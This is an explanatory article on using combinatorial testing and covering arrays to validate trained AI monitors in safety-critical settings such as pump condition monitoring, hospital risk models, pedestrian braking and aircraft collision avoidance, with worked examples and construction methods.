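# Combinatorial testing for validating AI-based monitors in safety-critical systems

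## AI-based monitors and the problem of testing them

An AI-based monitor is a trained model that watches a machine, a patient or a place and raises an alarm when it detects a dangerous condition. Combinatorial testing is a way to choose test inputs for such a monitor. The tester lists the conditions that can vary, such as lighting, weather or the severity of a fault, and builds a small set of tests in which every combination of a few of them occurs at least once. Engineers developed the method for ordinary software. They became interested in using it for AI because average accuracy, the usual measure of a trained model, is a poor guide to how the model performs under rare combinations of conditions, and because the coverage measures they use for safety-critical code do not carry over to neural networks.

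### How a monitor works

The model takes an input, such as sensor readings, a camera image, a page of text or a patient's record, and computes a score that should rise with the danger. The monitor raises the alarm if the score is above a threshold.

An industrial example comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring* (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built for the recirculation pumps of a simulated reactor. A neural network trained on normal operation reconstructs seven input signals, and the score is the size of its error. In medicine, a model can estimate from a hospital record how likely a patient is to die during the stay. The score is that probability, and the alarm would be a flag to the ward. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) evaluates such models on MIMIC-IV, a large collection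 of US hospital records. Many new cars have pedestrian automatic emergency braking, in which sensors scan the road, software determines whether a person is in the way, and the "alarm" is the car applying its own brakes.

A monitor can miss a dangerous condition or raise a false alarm when there is none. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but can increase misses. Villarreal and colleagues first set their threshold at the largest error seen in normal operation, then doubled it after finding that ordinary fluctuations could trigger an alarm. With the higher threshold, the monitor may miss a small fault that barely changes the score.

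The two errors need to be counted separately because danger is usually rare. One group in *Beyond Demographic Balance* consists of 472 Black patients, 41 of whom died. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be correct for 431 patients, an accuracy of 91%, but would miss every death. The model in the paper caught about 80% of the deaths and missed eight.

### Verification and validation

Verification is the check that a system meets its specification. Hayhurst (2001), in a tutorial on aviation software, puts it as the question "are we building the system right?" Validation is the check that the system is fit for its intended use, and that includes checking the specification itself. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", meaning data they use to assess a model while they are still developing it. That is a different thing.)

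A monitor can pass a standard test and do badly when the conditions vary. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, had given the Honda CR-V an "advanced" rating for night-time pedestrian braking, based on a standard test with dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that when IIHS varied the clothing and the street lighting, the CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of the runs. The car did not slow at all when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, in a pattern similar to the one road workers wear.

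### What an average leaves out

Developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train a model on the rest, and measure its accuracy on the held-out part. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) object that this measures performance only on data distributed like the training data, whereas the environments where models are deployed tend to differ.

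Even if conditions in the field don't change, a combination that is rare in the collected data is just as rare in the held-out data. If three independent conditions each hold 5% of the time, all three coincide in 0.0125% of cases, so a test set of 10,000 will contain about one such case and quite possibly none. A monitor that fails on all such cases loses about a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. Coincidences like this appear in accounts of accidents and failures. In *Assured Autonomy*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kuhn cites a camera that failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, and sensors that missed signs, lane markings and pedestrians because of rain, the angle of the car and the direction of the sun.

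High overall accuracy can hide failures on a particular combination of two conditions. *CB-SLICE* (2026) reports results for an image classifier that tells landbirds from waterbirds, each shown against land or water. Accuracy is 99.4% for landbirds on land and 96.1% for waterbirds on water, but falls to 83.2% for landbirds on water and 75.0% for waterbirds on land. If both kinds of bird were equally common and 95% of each appeared against their usual background, overall accuracy would be 96.8%, even though the model gets a quarter of the waterbirds on land wrong. Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

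It helps to break results down by one condition at a time, but that can mislead too. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, the study behind the IIHS figures, ran every combination of four outfits and three levels of street lighting with the cars on low beams. For the Mazda CX-5, the average reduction in speed before reaching the dummy was:

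| Street lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Averaged over the lighting levels, the reflective jacket does better than black clothing, 58% to 48%, but under the brightest lighting, the level the US government recommends, black does better. Whether the jacket helps depends on the light, so a figure for clothing alone or lighting alone can mislead. These results come from a few runs with one 2023 model, and the technology has improved since. The motoring organisation AAA found that night-time avoidance rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. Clothing still affected the results when AAA tested four vehicles at night. The AASHTO Journal reported in *AAA* that the effect of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance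 to a complete loss of detection.

A model can also pass every test with a single change and still fail when two changes are combined. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) gave four models that read both images and text 1,500 questions about pictures. Each question came in 40 versions with one change, such as a blurred picture or a mistyped question, and in 400 versions with one change to the picture and one to the text. Of the questions that the two Qwen models passed under all 40 single changes, 26 to 29% failed under at least one combined change. Under 0.6% of the answers to the combined versions of those questions failed, so an average over answers would have looked excellent. With 400 tries per question, some failures could be noise, but about 90% of them recurred on a rerun.

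Breaking down held-out results by combination works only when each combination has enough data. The hospital records in *Beyond Demographic Balance* contain 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance, and the median combination includes five deaths. With only five deaths, one more miss raises the measured miss rate by 20 percentage points. Testers therefore usually have to create rare combinations deliberately to learn how a monitor behaves under them.

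### Why code coverage does not fit a neural network

Engineers of ordinary safety-critical software decide when they have tested enough partly by measuring how much of the code their tests exercise. For the most critical aviation software, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a point where the program branches, and a condition is one of the true-or-false expressions that determine which branch it takes. MC/DC requires, among other things, tests showing that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself.

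Take the rule "sound the alarm if the pump is running and either the pressure is low or the temperature is high". It has three conditions and so eight combinations, but four tests will do:

1. Pump off, pressure low, temperature normal: no alarm.
2. Switch the pump on: alarm.
3. Restore the pressure: no alarm.
4. Raise the temperature: alarm.

Each step changes one condition, which changes the outcome. For a rule with N conditions, each appearing once, N + 1 tests are enough, whereas trying every combination takes 2^N.

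DO-178B, the aviation guidance that Hayhurst explains, requires MC/DC for level A software, which performs functions whose failure could be catastrophic. NASA also calls for 100% MC/DC in its safety-critical software. The tests come from the requirements, and measuring coverage afterwards reveals code that no test has run, which might do something the requirements don't specify.

Structural coverage shows almost nothing about how a neural network behaves. The network's program is mostly multiplications and additions, which run in much the same way for every input. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training (the pump monitor has about 250,000), which are not branches in the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out that a single test case can give a neural network 100% structural coverage,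 so an engineer could reach the target with one image and still know almost nothing about how the network will handle another.

Some researchers count how many of the network's internal units the tests activate. Kuhn considers this too indirect, with no clear relation to accuracy, and proposes measuring which combinations of input conditions the tests include. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European aviation regulator will initially accept no machine-learning components at the two most critical levels, and that the first release of the planned international standard also excludes those levels. A US report of June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, still calls for new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

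### Covering small combinations

Testing a monitor on every combination of inputs quickly becomes impractical. If ten properties of its surroundings can vary, and the tester distinguishes four settings of each, there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 combinations. Testing them all nonstop at one per minute would take about two years. An eleventh property with four settings would increase that to about eight years.

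In combinatorial testing, a factor is a property of the input or its surroundings that can vary, and a value is one of the finitely many settings it can take in the tests. An interaction is a choice of values for some of the factors, such as "reflective clothing and rain". The strength, written t, is the number of factors in each interaction that the tests must cover.

Consider a braking system with three factors of two values each: clothing (dark or reflective), street lighting (off or on) and weather (dry or rain). There are eight full combinations. At strength 2 there are twelve interactions, because three pairs of factors can each take four combinations of values. Four tests contain all twelve:

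| Test | Clothing | Lighting | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dark | Off | Dry |
| 2 | Dark | On | Rain |
| 3 | Reflective | Off | Rain |
| 4 | Reflective | On | Dry |

Any two columns of the table contain all four pairs of values. A tester who started from test 1 and changed one factor at a time would also run four tests, but would cover only nine of the twelve pairs, missing reflective clothing in the rain, for example. If the system fails only when the clothing is reflective, the lighting is off and the weather is dry, none of the four tests will trigger the failure. Catching such a failure for certain requires strength 3, which with three factors means testing all eight combinations.

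In combinatorial testing, the tester chooses a strength, usually two or three and sometimes more, and looks for a small table of tests, called a covering array, that contains every interaction of that strength at least once. With ten factors of four values each, there are 720 interactions of strength 2 (45 pairs of factors, 16 combinations each). Each test contains 45 of them, so a few dozen tests can cover them all. The method relies on most failures needing only a few conditions to coincide, and the table guarantees only that each small combination is tested. In Wan and Wang's experiments, tables of 25 joint tests built to cover pairs found only 53 to 57% of the vulnerable questions for the Qwen models.

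### Where the method came from

Combinatorial testing began in the design of experiments, where statisticians used orthogonal arrays to study many treatments in few trials. These are tables in which every pair of settings occurs equally often. Software testers adopted them in the 1980s and later required only that each pair occur at least once, which allows smaller tables. One test of each combination is enough for a conventional program because it usually fails every time it runs with a combination that triggers a fault. Cody and colleagues warn that this may not hold for machine learning, where a model can handle one example of a combination correctly and get the next one wrong.

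NIST studied the method for conventional software for many years and has since extended it to AI, largely with researchers at Virginia Tech. Their joint project, *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, held its first workshop in September 2024, with participants from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Pentagon's office for operational testing, among others. A short course followed in 2025. The project covers how to design tests and how to measure which combinations a dataset already contains. Apparently no one has yet published a case of using a covering array to qualify an AI-based monitor for service. Most of the evidence comes from conventional software, image classifiers and driving systems.

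## Describing the inputs as factors and values

A covering array can only combine conditions that the tester has listed. This list, called the input model, consists of the factors, a finite set of values for each factor, and the constraints, which are rules about values that cannot occur together. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) formally defines the model as a triple of these parts and calls the factors "parameters". A test assigns one value to every factor and is valid if it satisfies all the constraints.

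For ordinary software, the factors are often the program's own inputs, such as the fields of a form. For a monitor that reads camera images, a single pixel means nothing by itself, so the tester instead describes the scene with factors such as the time of day, the weather and the pedestrian's clothes. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, treat such metadata as a surrogate for the features that a neural network learns. The surrogate is imperfect because the network may respond to something in the image that the tester hasn't described.

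### Collecting the factors

Engineers usually start from the conditions in which the monitor should work, called the operational design domain in driving and aviation. Standards bodies have published lists of what this domain can contain. One is in ISO 21448, a car-safety standard about hazards that arise even when no component has failed. Madala, Do and Avalos-Gonzalez (2021) turned the standard's table of 12 factors into an input model in *A Dependency-based Combinatorial Approach for Reducing Effort for Scenario-based Safety Analysis*. Climate has eight values, road shape has 16, and the condition of the vehicle itself has ten, including a dirty sensor and a fogged-up one. The table allows about 170 billion full combinations, but 266 tests cover every pair of values and 4,032 cover every triple.

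Testers should check a published table before using it as an input model, because each test takes exactly one value from each factor. The ISO table lists rain, fog and wind as values of climate, so no test built from it will combine rain and wind, at any strength. No test will include a downhill curve either, because "curve" and "downhill" are both values of road shape. Conditions that can coincide should be separate factors. Testers sometimes merge factors deliberately to reduce the number of combinations. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, give the example of merging the type and intensity of precipitation, and advise checking afterwards that the merger has not hidden a safety-relevant difference.

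Hazard analysis instead starts with experts asking what could go wrong and which conditions would have to hold for it to happen. Madala and colleagues point out that this relies on brainstorming, and that simulation will never test a scenario the experts overlooked. Past incidents can fill some of the gaps. For the fatal crash involving a white truck against a bright sky, NIST's *Autonomous Systems* page also lists the truck's height and its angle to the car as factors. The ISO table includes trucks and backlighting, but not the colour or height of a truck.

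What the developer claims about conditions that are not on the list also matters. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) distinguishes restrictive definitions, which include only what they name, from permissive ones, which include everything they do not exclude. If the team forgets hail, a restrictive definition leaves the monitor unapproved for hail, which is inconvenient but safe if someone enforces the restriction. With a permissive definition, the developer has claimed that the monitor works in hail without ever testing it.

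### Cutting quantities into ranges

Speed, vibration and the height of the sun vary continuously, so the tester has to divide them up first, as Cody and colleagues note. Testers usually split each quantity into ranges and test one or more points in each range. This assumes that the monitor behaves much the same throughout a range. If it doesn't, the tests can miss a fault in a range that counts as covered.

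Suppose glare makes a monitor miss pedestrians when the road is wet and the sun is between 4 and 8 degrees above the horizon. The tester divides the sun's height, from 0 to 60 degrees, into three equal ranges and tests each at its midpoint (10, 30 and 50 degrees). The covering array includes a test with low sun and a wet road, but the monitor passes it because the sun is at 10 degrees. The tests cover every pair of values but miss the fault, and repeating them at the same midpoints would not reveal it.

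Choosing a random height within the range for each test helps, but slowly. The faulty band covers 4 of the 20 degrees, so each test with low sun and a wet road has a 20% chance of hitting it, and it takes 14 such tests to have a 95% chance of at least one hit. The tester could also divide the height into 5-degree ranges. The first two midpoints are then 2.5 and 7.5 degrees, and the test at 7.5 finds the fault. But the factor now has 12 values instead of three, so if the road surface has five values, covering all pairs takes at least 60 tests, where 15 might have been enough. And if the faulty band had run from 3 to 7 degrees, tests at the new midpoints would have missed it too.

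The standards give little guidance on choosing values. *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation* (2023) notes that ISO 21448 suggests no concrete strategy for selecting discrete values or sampling continuous ones. Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose using narrower ranges where a quantity has more influence on safety. Their case study is VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They divided the difference in altitude into ranges of 30 feet, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320, and the time to closest approach into ranges of one second. They kept the ranges equal in width within each quantity, although they suspect that some parts of the time scale need finer resolution than others. They count a combination of ranges as covered once one scenario falls inside it, but state that this does not establish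 that the model behaves correctly there.

For quantities with a known limit, testers add values at the limit and just beyond it. *CornerCase* (2026) automates this for network software by using a language model to turn a rule such as "between 0 and 255" into the test values −1, 0, 1, 254, 255 and 256. For a monitor, the relevant limits would be those of a sensor's rated range, or the smallest leak that the specification requires the monitor to detect. Such tests find mistakes at documented limits, but a trained model also has undocumented ones. Tests at 0, 20, 40 and 60 degrees would have missed the glare fault, just as the midpoints did.

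The model should also contain abnormal values, such as a frozen sensor, a missing signal or a dirty lens. Testers often allow only one of these per test. If a monitor rejects an input because one signal is missing, testers can't tell how the monitor would have handled a frozen second signal.

### Ruling out combinations

Constraints exclude tests that nobody could run, and programs that generate covering arrays can apply them. The VerticalCAS study derives one from the limit on how fast an aircraft can climb or descend. In its scenarios, the other aircraft flies level, and the aircraft with the system can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. Ten seconds before closest approach, it can therefore change the altitude difference by at most 533 feet. Two aircraft more than 633 feet apart in altitude at that point cannot come within 100 feet of each other, the threshold for a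 near-collision, so the study excludes those cases. When closest approach is about 26 seconds or more away, the study includes the whole range of 1,500 feet.

A second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together, the two constraints reduce 192,000 combinations to 76,416. Unlike impossible combinations, the encounters removed by the second constraint do occur, but the study excludes them as non-critical. That may be reasonable when looking for missed dangers, but a monitor can still raise a false alarm in such an encounter, and a wrong advisory might bring the aircraft back together. Impossible combinations are worth recording separately from those judged unimportant.

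Stefani and colleagues reduced the number of combinations more by simplifying the inputs than by applying constraints. They fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignored the system's previous advisory, which cut the full set of 55,296,000 combinations to 192,000, a reduction of 99.7%. As a result, the tests cannot find a fault that appears only when the other aircraft is climbing.

A mistaken constraint does the same kind of damage but is harder to notice. For example, the plausible constraint "no rain under a clear sky" would exclude showers in sunshine, which do occur, and low sun on a wet road is a hard case for a camera. Madala and colleagues recommend also analysing combinations that seem infeasible, because they may reveal unknown hazards.

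### The Bosch pedestrian study

Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, worked through the whole process at Bosch. Their first example is a road-safety test scenario in which a child steps into the road at an intersection in front of an approaching car. A domain expert described what the camera might see using ten factors:

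- time of day (four values), haze or fog (two), road surface (five, including dry, wet and icy), sky (three) and rain (two)
- reflections on the road (two) and shadows on the road (two)
- adult or child; pedestrian, jogger or cyclist; and low or high contrast with the background

Multiplying these gives 11,520 full combinations, and there are 323 pairs of values. The team then added an illustrative constraint that a wet or icy road always has reflections, which removes 2,304 of the full combinations but only two of the pairs. PICT, a free tool from Microsoft, covered the remaining 321 pairs in 21 tests. This is close to the minimum, since time of day and road surface alone have 20 combinations, each needing its own test. Covering all triples took 73 tests, and all combinations of four factors took 210.

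Bosch already had eight scenarios of this kind. They covered 175 of the 321 pairs (54.5%), and PICT added 15 tests to cover the rest. The team also chose tests at random, to approximate driving around and collecting whatever turns up. With 21 random tests, about 28 pairs were missing. With 50, about three were missing, and with 100, usually none were. Random collection can therefore cover every pair in a small model like this one, but it takes about five times as many tests.

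In a second model, the team described the road itself and its lanes. Here the savings are much larger:

| Model | Factors | Full combinations | Pairs | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 7 | 272,160 | 1,185 | 185 |
| Lane | 8 | 6.8 million | 1,789 | 210 |
| Road and lane | 15 | 1.8 trillion | 6,604 | 420 |
| Road, lane and friction | 16 | 7.4 trillion | 7,088 | 420 |

For the last row, the team added a new factor, road friction, with four values from very low to high. Starting from scratch would still take 420 tests, because each test can also include a friction value. But a developer who has already run 420 tests wants to keep them, and all of them were run assuming normal friction. The new factor adds 484 pairs, and the old tests cover only the 121 with normal friction, so their coverage falls from 100% to about 95%. PICT needed 63 new tests to restore full coverage.

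When the team instead gave the old tests random friction values, the set already contained every pair in nine trials out of ten and needed one more test in the tenth. This suggests that people collecting data could take the easy precaution of letting conditions vary, and recording them, even if those conditions are not in the model yet.

Data sets often lack the detailed records that a model of this kind needs. Gladisch and colleagues also examined Cityscapes, a public collection of street photographs, but its metadata were not detailed enough. They used the labels for objects in the pictures instead, treating each of 34 labels as either present or absent. The training pictures contained 89.8% of the 2,244 possible pairs of label values. Three labels that never vary account for about 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs. One of them marks the recording car, which is in every picture, but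 PICT still proposed pictures without it because the model lacked a few constraints that would have ruled them out.

The study measured the size and coverage of the test sets. It did not run a pedestrian detector on them, so it provides no evidence about how many faults such tests would find.

### Finding out which factors matter

Every extra factor adds combinations, so it helps to know which ones affect the monitor. Lanus and colleagues published a way to measure this in 2024, which Lanus and Freeman summarise. They first build a test set that contains every interaction. Then they remove every example of one interaction from the training data and train a model from scratch. They compare its performance on test examples that contain the missing interaction with its performance on the rest. They repeat this for each interaction, keeping the size of the training set, the architecture and the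 other settings the same.

They tried it on satellite images in which a model had to find aircraft. Precision is the share of the model's detections that really are aircraft, and recall is the share of the aircraft that it finds. If a monitor's alarms take the place of detections, low recall means many misses. Slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024) give a p-value for each factor, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if leaving out its interactions made no difference:

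| Factor | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Landscape type (biome) | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Viewing angle (maximum) | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, landscape, hour and resolution had a significant effect on both measures, season only on recall, and the satellite's viewing angle on neither. A control analysis found no significant effect on either measure. The evidence is strongest for landscape and hour, the only factors that remain significant at a threshold of 0.005, which allows for the table's ten comparisons. The p-values don't show how large the effects were, and a high p-value is weak grounds for dropping a factor. For example, steeper viewing angles than those in the data might well matter.

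The method requires a lot of computation because it needs one training run per interaction, which would mean 321 runs for the ten-factor Bosch model. It also works only for factors that somebody has recorded for every image, so it can help to shorten a list of candidates but cannot add to it.

### Ways of drafting the list

Most input models begin with experts writing down what they know, so the result depends on which experts take part. One remedy is to involve people with different knowledge. At Bosch, computer vision specialists could describe visual effects in one part of the model while driver assistance specialists described roads in another, and a tool combined the parts. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) decide how often each value should occur by looking first for real-world data,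 then for data from a representative simulation, then for a physically sensible assumption, and only then asking experts or consulting standards. If all of these fail, they mark the parameter as undefined, which keeps the gap visible.

A classification tree, a method Grochtmann and Grimm developed in 1993, gives the list more structure by showing factors as branches that can divide further. Precipitation might split into none, rain and snow, and rain into light and heavy, so that the heaviness of rain is considered only when it rains. The tree makes it easier to see whether a branch is complete, but it provides no rule for choosing the branches, and beginners tend to include too many. Links between branches, such as rain making the road wet, need separate rules. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls for something more general than a tree when operating conditions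 are complex.

The usual candidate for describing the inputs is an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. For example, it can state that a lane is part of a road and that a pedestrian is a road user. In a 2020 keynote at IWCT, a workshop on combinatorial testing, Franz Wotawa of Graz University of Technology described how to map an ontology to an input model. According to NIST's summaries of the work, the conversion is automatic and has been tried in an industrial case study. Engineers can reuse the ontology for another system in the same environment. But an ontology of roads and traffic describes the monitor's surroundings, so it will not include a scratched lens or a delayed signal unless someone extends it to cover the equipment.

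Madala and colleagues add an analysis of dependencies, in which they find the largest group of factors that influence each other and use its size as the strength. Rain affects the state of the road, but neither affects the time of day, so for these three factors they would cover pairs and reduce 36 combinations to 12. The weakness is that factors that don't influence each other can still jointly affect the monitor. Street lighting does not influence what pedestrians wear, yet in Kidd and Spivey's tests the Mazda's braking depended on both. Covering only pairs could likewise miss a failure that occurs only when rain, puddles and darkness are combined.

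Their experiment does not settle the question. In a simulation of a car cutting in, 80 tests found the same two causes of collision as all 640 combinations. However, both causes were particular starting distances of the test vehicle, and it crashed at those distances whatever the other settings were. Any set of tests that included each distance once would have found them. A later paper, *The Need for Dependency Coverage for Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues, 2022), proposes measuring how many of the relationships between components and operating conditions the tests cover. That measure counts only known relationships, so it leaves out any that the people listing them missed.

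Language models can now write a first draft of the factors and values. Furman, Farchi and colleagues at IBM reported their experience with this at IWCT (2025). The model they prompted easily supplied factors and values in common testing scenarios, and prompting it for further use cases helped to identify possible interactions and constraints. This reduces the expertise a newcomer needs, but the drafts are a starting point for experts. The details that matter for a particular monitor tend to be local, such as a pump that vibrates at one speed or a ward that enters blood results late, and a language model has no information about them unless the prompt includes them.

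### Factors that nobody listed

All of these approaches share the central weakness of combinatorial testing, which is that no later step can account for a factor or value missing from the input model. The generator will not vary it, its absence does not lower the coverage figure, and an analysis of the failures cannot identify it as the cause. The old Bosch tests had 100% coverage until someone considered friction. The standard braking test that the Honda CR-V did well on used dummies in dark clothes, so it could not have shown the effect of reflective strips.

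The test equipment can also leave out a factor. Madala and colleagues varied the number of other vehicles in their simulation and were surprised that it had no effect. By default, the simulator made these vehicles obey traffic rules and keep a minimum distance, so no test included drivers who break the rules, even though the input model had a factor for traffic.

If two inputs have the same value for every factor but the monitor handles one correctly and fails on the other, the cause may be an unlisted factor, a value range that is too wide, or just the irregular behaviour of a trained model. Comparing such pairs is one of the few ways to find a missing factor before it contributes to an accident.

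Input models need upkeep throughout the life of a system. *Syntactic and Semantic Differencing for Combinatorial Models of Test Designs* (2017) notes that testers must frequently update the model by hand as software changes, and that real models are too large and complex for anyone to compare versions by hand. Testers also have to update a monitor's model for changes outside the software, such as a new camera, a different supplier of pumps or a change in what road workers wear.

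## Building the test set with covering arrays

After building the input model, the tester needs a table of tests that contains every interaction of the chosen strength in as few rows as possible. Mathematicians know the smallest table only in special cases, but free programs can often find a fairly small one in seconds. Size matters most when each test is expensive, such as staging a scene on a test track or running a pump with a damaged bearing.

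### Covering arrays and orthogonal arrays

A covering array CA(N; t, k, v) is a table with N rows and k columns, filled with v symbols, in which any t columns contain all v^t combinations of symbols at least once. Each row is a test, each column is a factor, each symbol is a value, and t is the strength. The four tests that covered every pair of values for clothing, lighting and weather form a CA(4; 2, 3, 2). The smallest possible N for a given t, k and v is the covering array number, CAN(t, k, v).

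The older orthogonal arrays are stricter than covering arrays. An orthogonal array contains each combination exactly λ times, while a covering array contains each at least λ times, where λ is usually 1 (Hiess and Kampel, 2025, *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*). Equal frequencies help statisticians estimate the effect of each factor separately, but they require more tests. For the pairs of five three-valued factors, the smallest covering array has 11 rows and the smallest orthogonal array has 18.

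The difference in size between orthogonal and covering arrays is larger when factors have different numbers of values. In the ten-factor Bosch model, time of day has four values and road surface has five, so an orthogonal array needs a multiple of 20 rows. Other pairs of factors require multiples of 8 and 9, and the array must therefore have at least 360 rows. PICT covered the pairs in 21 tests, although with one constraint added.

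A tester can also set λ above 1 in a covering array. With λ = 3, for example, every interaction occurs in at least three tests. A higher λ is worth considering for a trained model because Cody and colleagues warn that one example of a combination may not be enough.

### Nine tests instead of 81

Suppose a pedestrian monitor has four factors of three values each: lighting, weather, clothing and the speed of the car. Number the values 0, 1 and 2. Let a be the lighting and b the weather, and write down all nine combinations of the two. Then set the clothing to a + b and the speed to a + 2b, keeping only the remainder after division by 3:

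| Test | Lighting (a) | Weather (b) | Clothing (a + b) | Speed (a + 2b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns read 00, 12, 21, 11, 20, 02, 22, 01 and 10, which are all nine combinations of clothing and speed. Each combination belongs to exactly one test because subtracting the clothing number from the speed number gives b, and subtracting b from the clothing number gives a. Similar arithmetic works for the other pairs of columns.

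The table is a CA(9; 2, 4, 3) with nine tests, whereas testing every combination would take 3^4 = 81. Nine is the minimum, because lighting and weather alone have nine combinations. The table is an orthogonal array, since each of the 54 pairs of values occurs exactly once. The same method works for any prime number v and gives v² tests for v + 1 factors with v values each. For example, six factors with five values each take 25 tests, compared with 15,625 for every combination.

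### How the number of tests grows

Any t factors with v values each have v^t combinations, and each test covers only one of them, so a covering array needs at least v^t rows. If the factors have different numbers of values, the lower bound is the product of the t largest value counts.

*Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST guide (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), gives covering array sizes for an example about as large as a modest input model. The example has nine Android phone settings with three to five values each, or 172,800 combinations. The lower limits in the table follow from the rule above.

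| Strength | Lower limit | Tests generated | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 29 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 100 | 137 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 400 | 625 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 1,600 | 2,532 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 6,400 | 9,168 | 5.3% |

Each step up in strength multiplies the number of tests by about four, roughly the number of values per factor. The guide assumes 15 minutes per test, so covering all pairs takes about seven hours, all triples 34 hours, and all six-way combinations almost 2,300 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

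Adding factors increases the number of tests much less. The guide's example is a panel of 34 on-off switches, which has 17 billion possible settings. Only 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 cover every combination for any four. Each test contains 5,984 three-switch combinations, and that number grows with every switch added.

For a fixed strength t and number of values v, the number of tests needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors, k. We can see this by filling N rows at random. A given interaction appears in a given row with probability 1/v^t, so it is missing from all N rows with probability (1 − 1/v^t)^N. There are C(k, t) · v^t interactions, where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors out of k, so the average number missing is C(k, t) · v^t · (1 − 1/v^t)^N. Once that average is below 1, at least one table must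 have none missing, because if every table missed at least one interaction, the average would be at least 1.

Solving for N gives an upper limit of roughly t · v^t · ln(kv) tests, where ln is the natural logarithm. Forbes, Lawrence and colleagues (2008) cite the same figure in *Refining the In-Parameter-Order Strategy for Constructing Covering Arrays*. Doubling the number of factors adds a fixed number of tests to this limit, however many factors there were before. The limit is higher than necessary. For the switch panel, the average number of missing triples falls below 1 at 81 tests, but the actual table has 33.

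Adding a factor with two or three values therefore requires few extra tests, but splitting a factor into narrow ranges, such as 5-degree ranges for the sun's height, requires many. Kuhn and colleagues advise using no more than eight or ten values per factor.

### The exact answer for pairs of two-valued factors

Mathematicians have solved the problem completely when every factor has two values and the strength is 2. N tests are enough for up to C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉) factors, where ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up:

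| Tests | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most factors | 3 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 35 | 56 | 126 |

*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan et al., 2026) describes Kleitman and Spencer's construction. In a table of ten tests, every factor is 1 in the first test. Across the other nine, each factor has five 0s and four 1s, in a different arrangement for each factor. There are C(9, 5) = 126 such arrangements, so the table can hold up to 126 factors.

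This covers every pair of values for any two factors. Both factors are 1 in the first test. In the other nine tests, each factor has four 1s and five 0s. The two factors don't have their 1s in exactly the same tests, so each is 1 at least once while the other is 0. Both are 0 in at least one test because two sets of five 0s cannot fit into nine tests without overlapping.

The formula can be used to check published figures. Six tests are enough to cover every pair of ten two-valued inputs, fewer than the 13 given by Ahmed, Sahib and colleagues (2016) in *Optimum Design of PIλDμ Controller for an Automatic Voltage Regulator System*. Thirteen tests can cover every triple, as a table in the NIST guide shows.

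Covering every pair of values among 100 two-valued factors takes at least 10 tests, but practical tools generate more. According to Ukai, Qu and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating covering array generation by combinatorial join for industry scale software testing*, NIST's free tool ACTS uses 14 tests and PICT uses 15.

### Building a table with IPOG

No such formula exists for most input models, so the tools build their tables step by step. IPOG, the algorithm behind ACTS, starts with all value combinations of the first t factors, then adds the remaining factors one at a time. For each one, it adds a column and gives each row the value that covers the most new interactions (horizontal growth). If some interactions are still missing, it adds rows for them (vertical growth).

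The braking system example can be extended from three factors (clothing, lighting and weather) to four by adding a lens that is clean or dirty. The covering array has strength 2.

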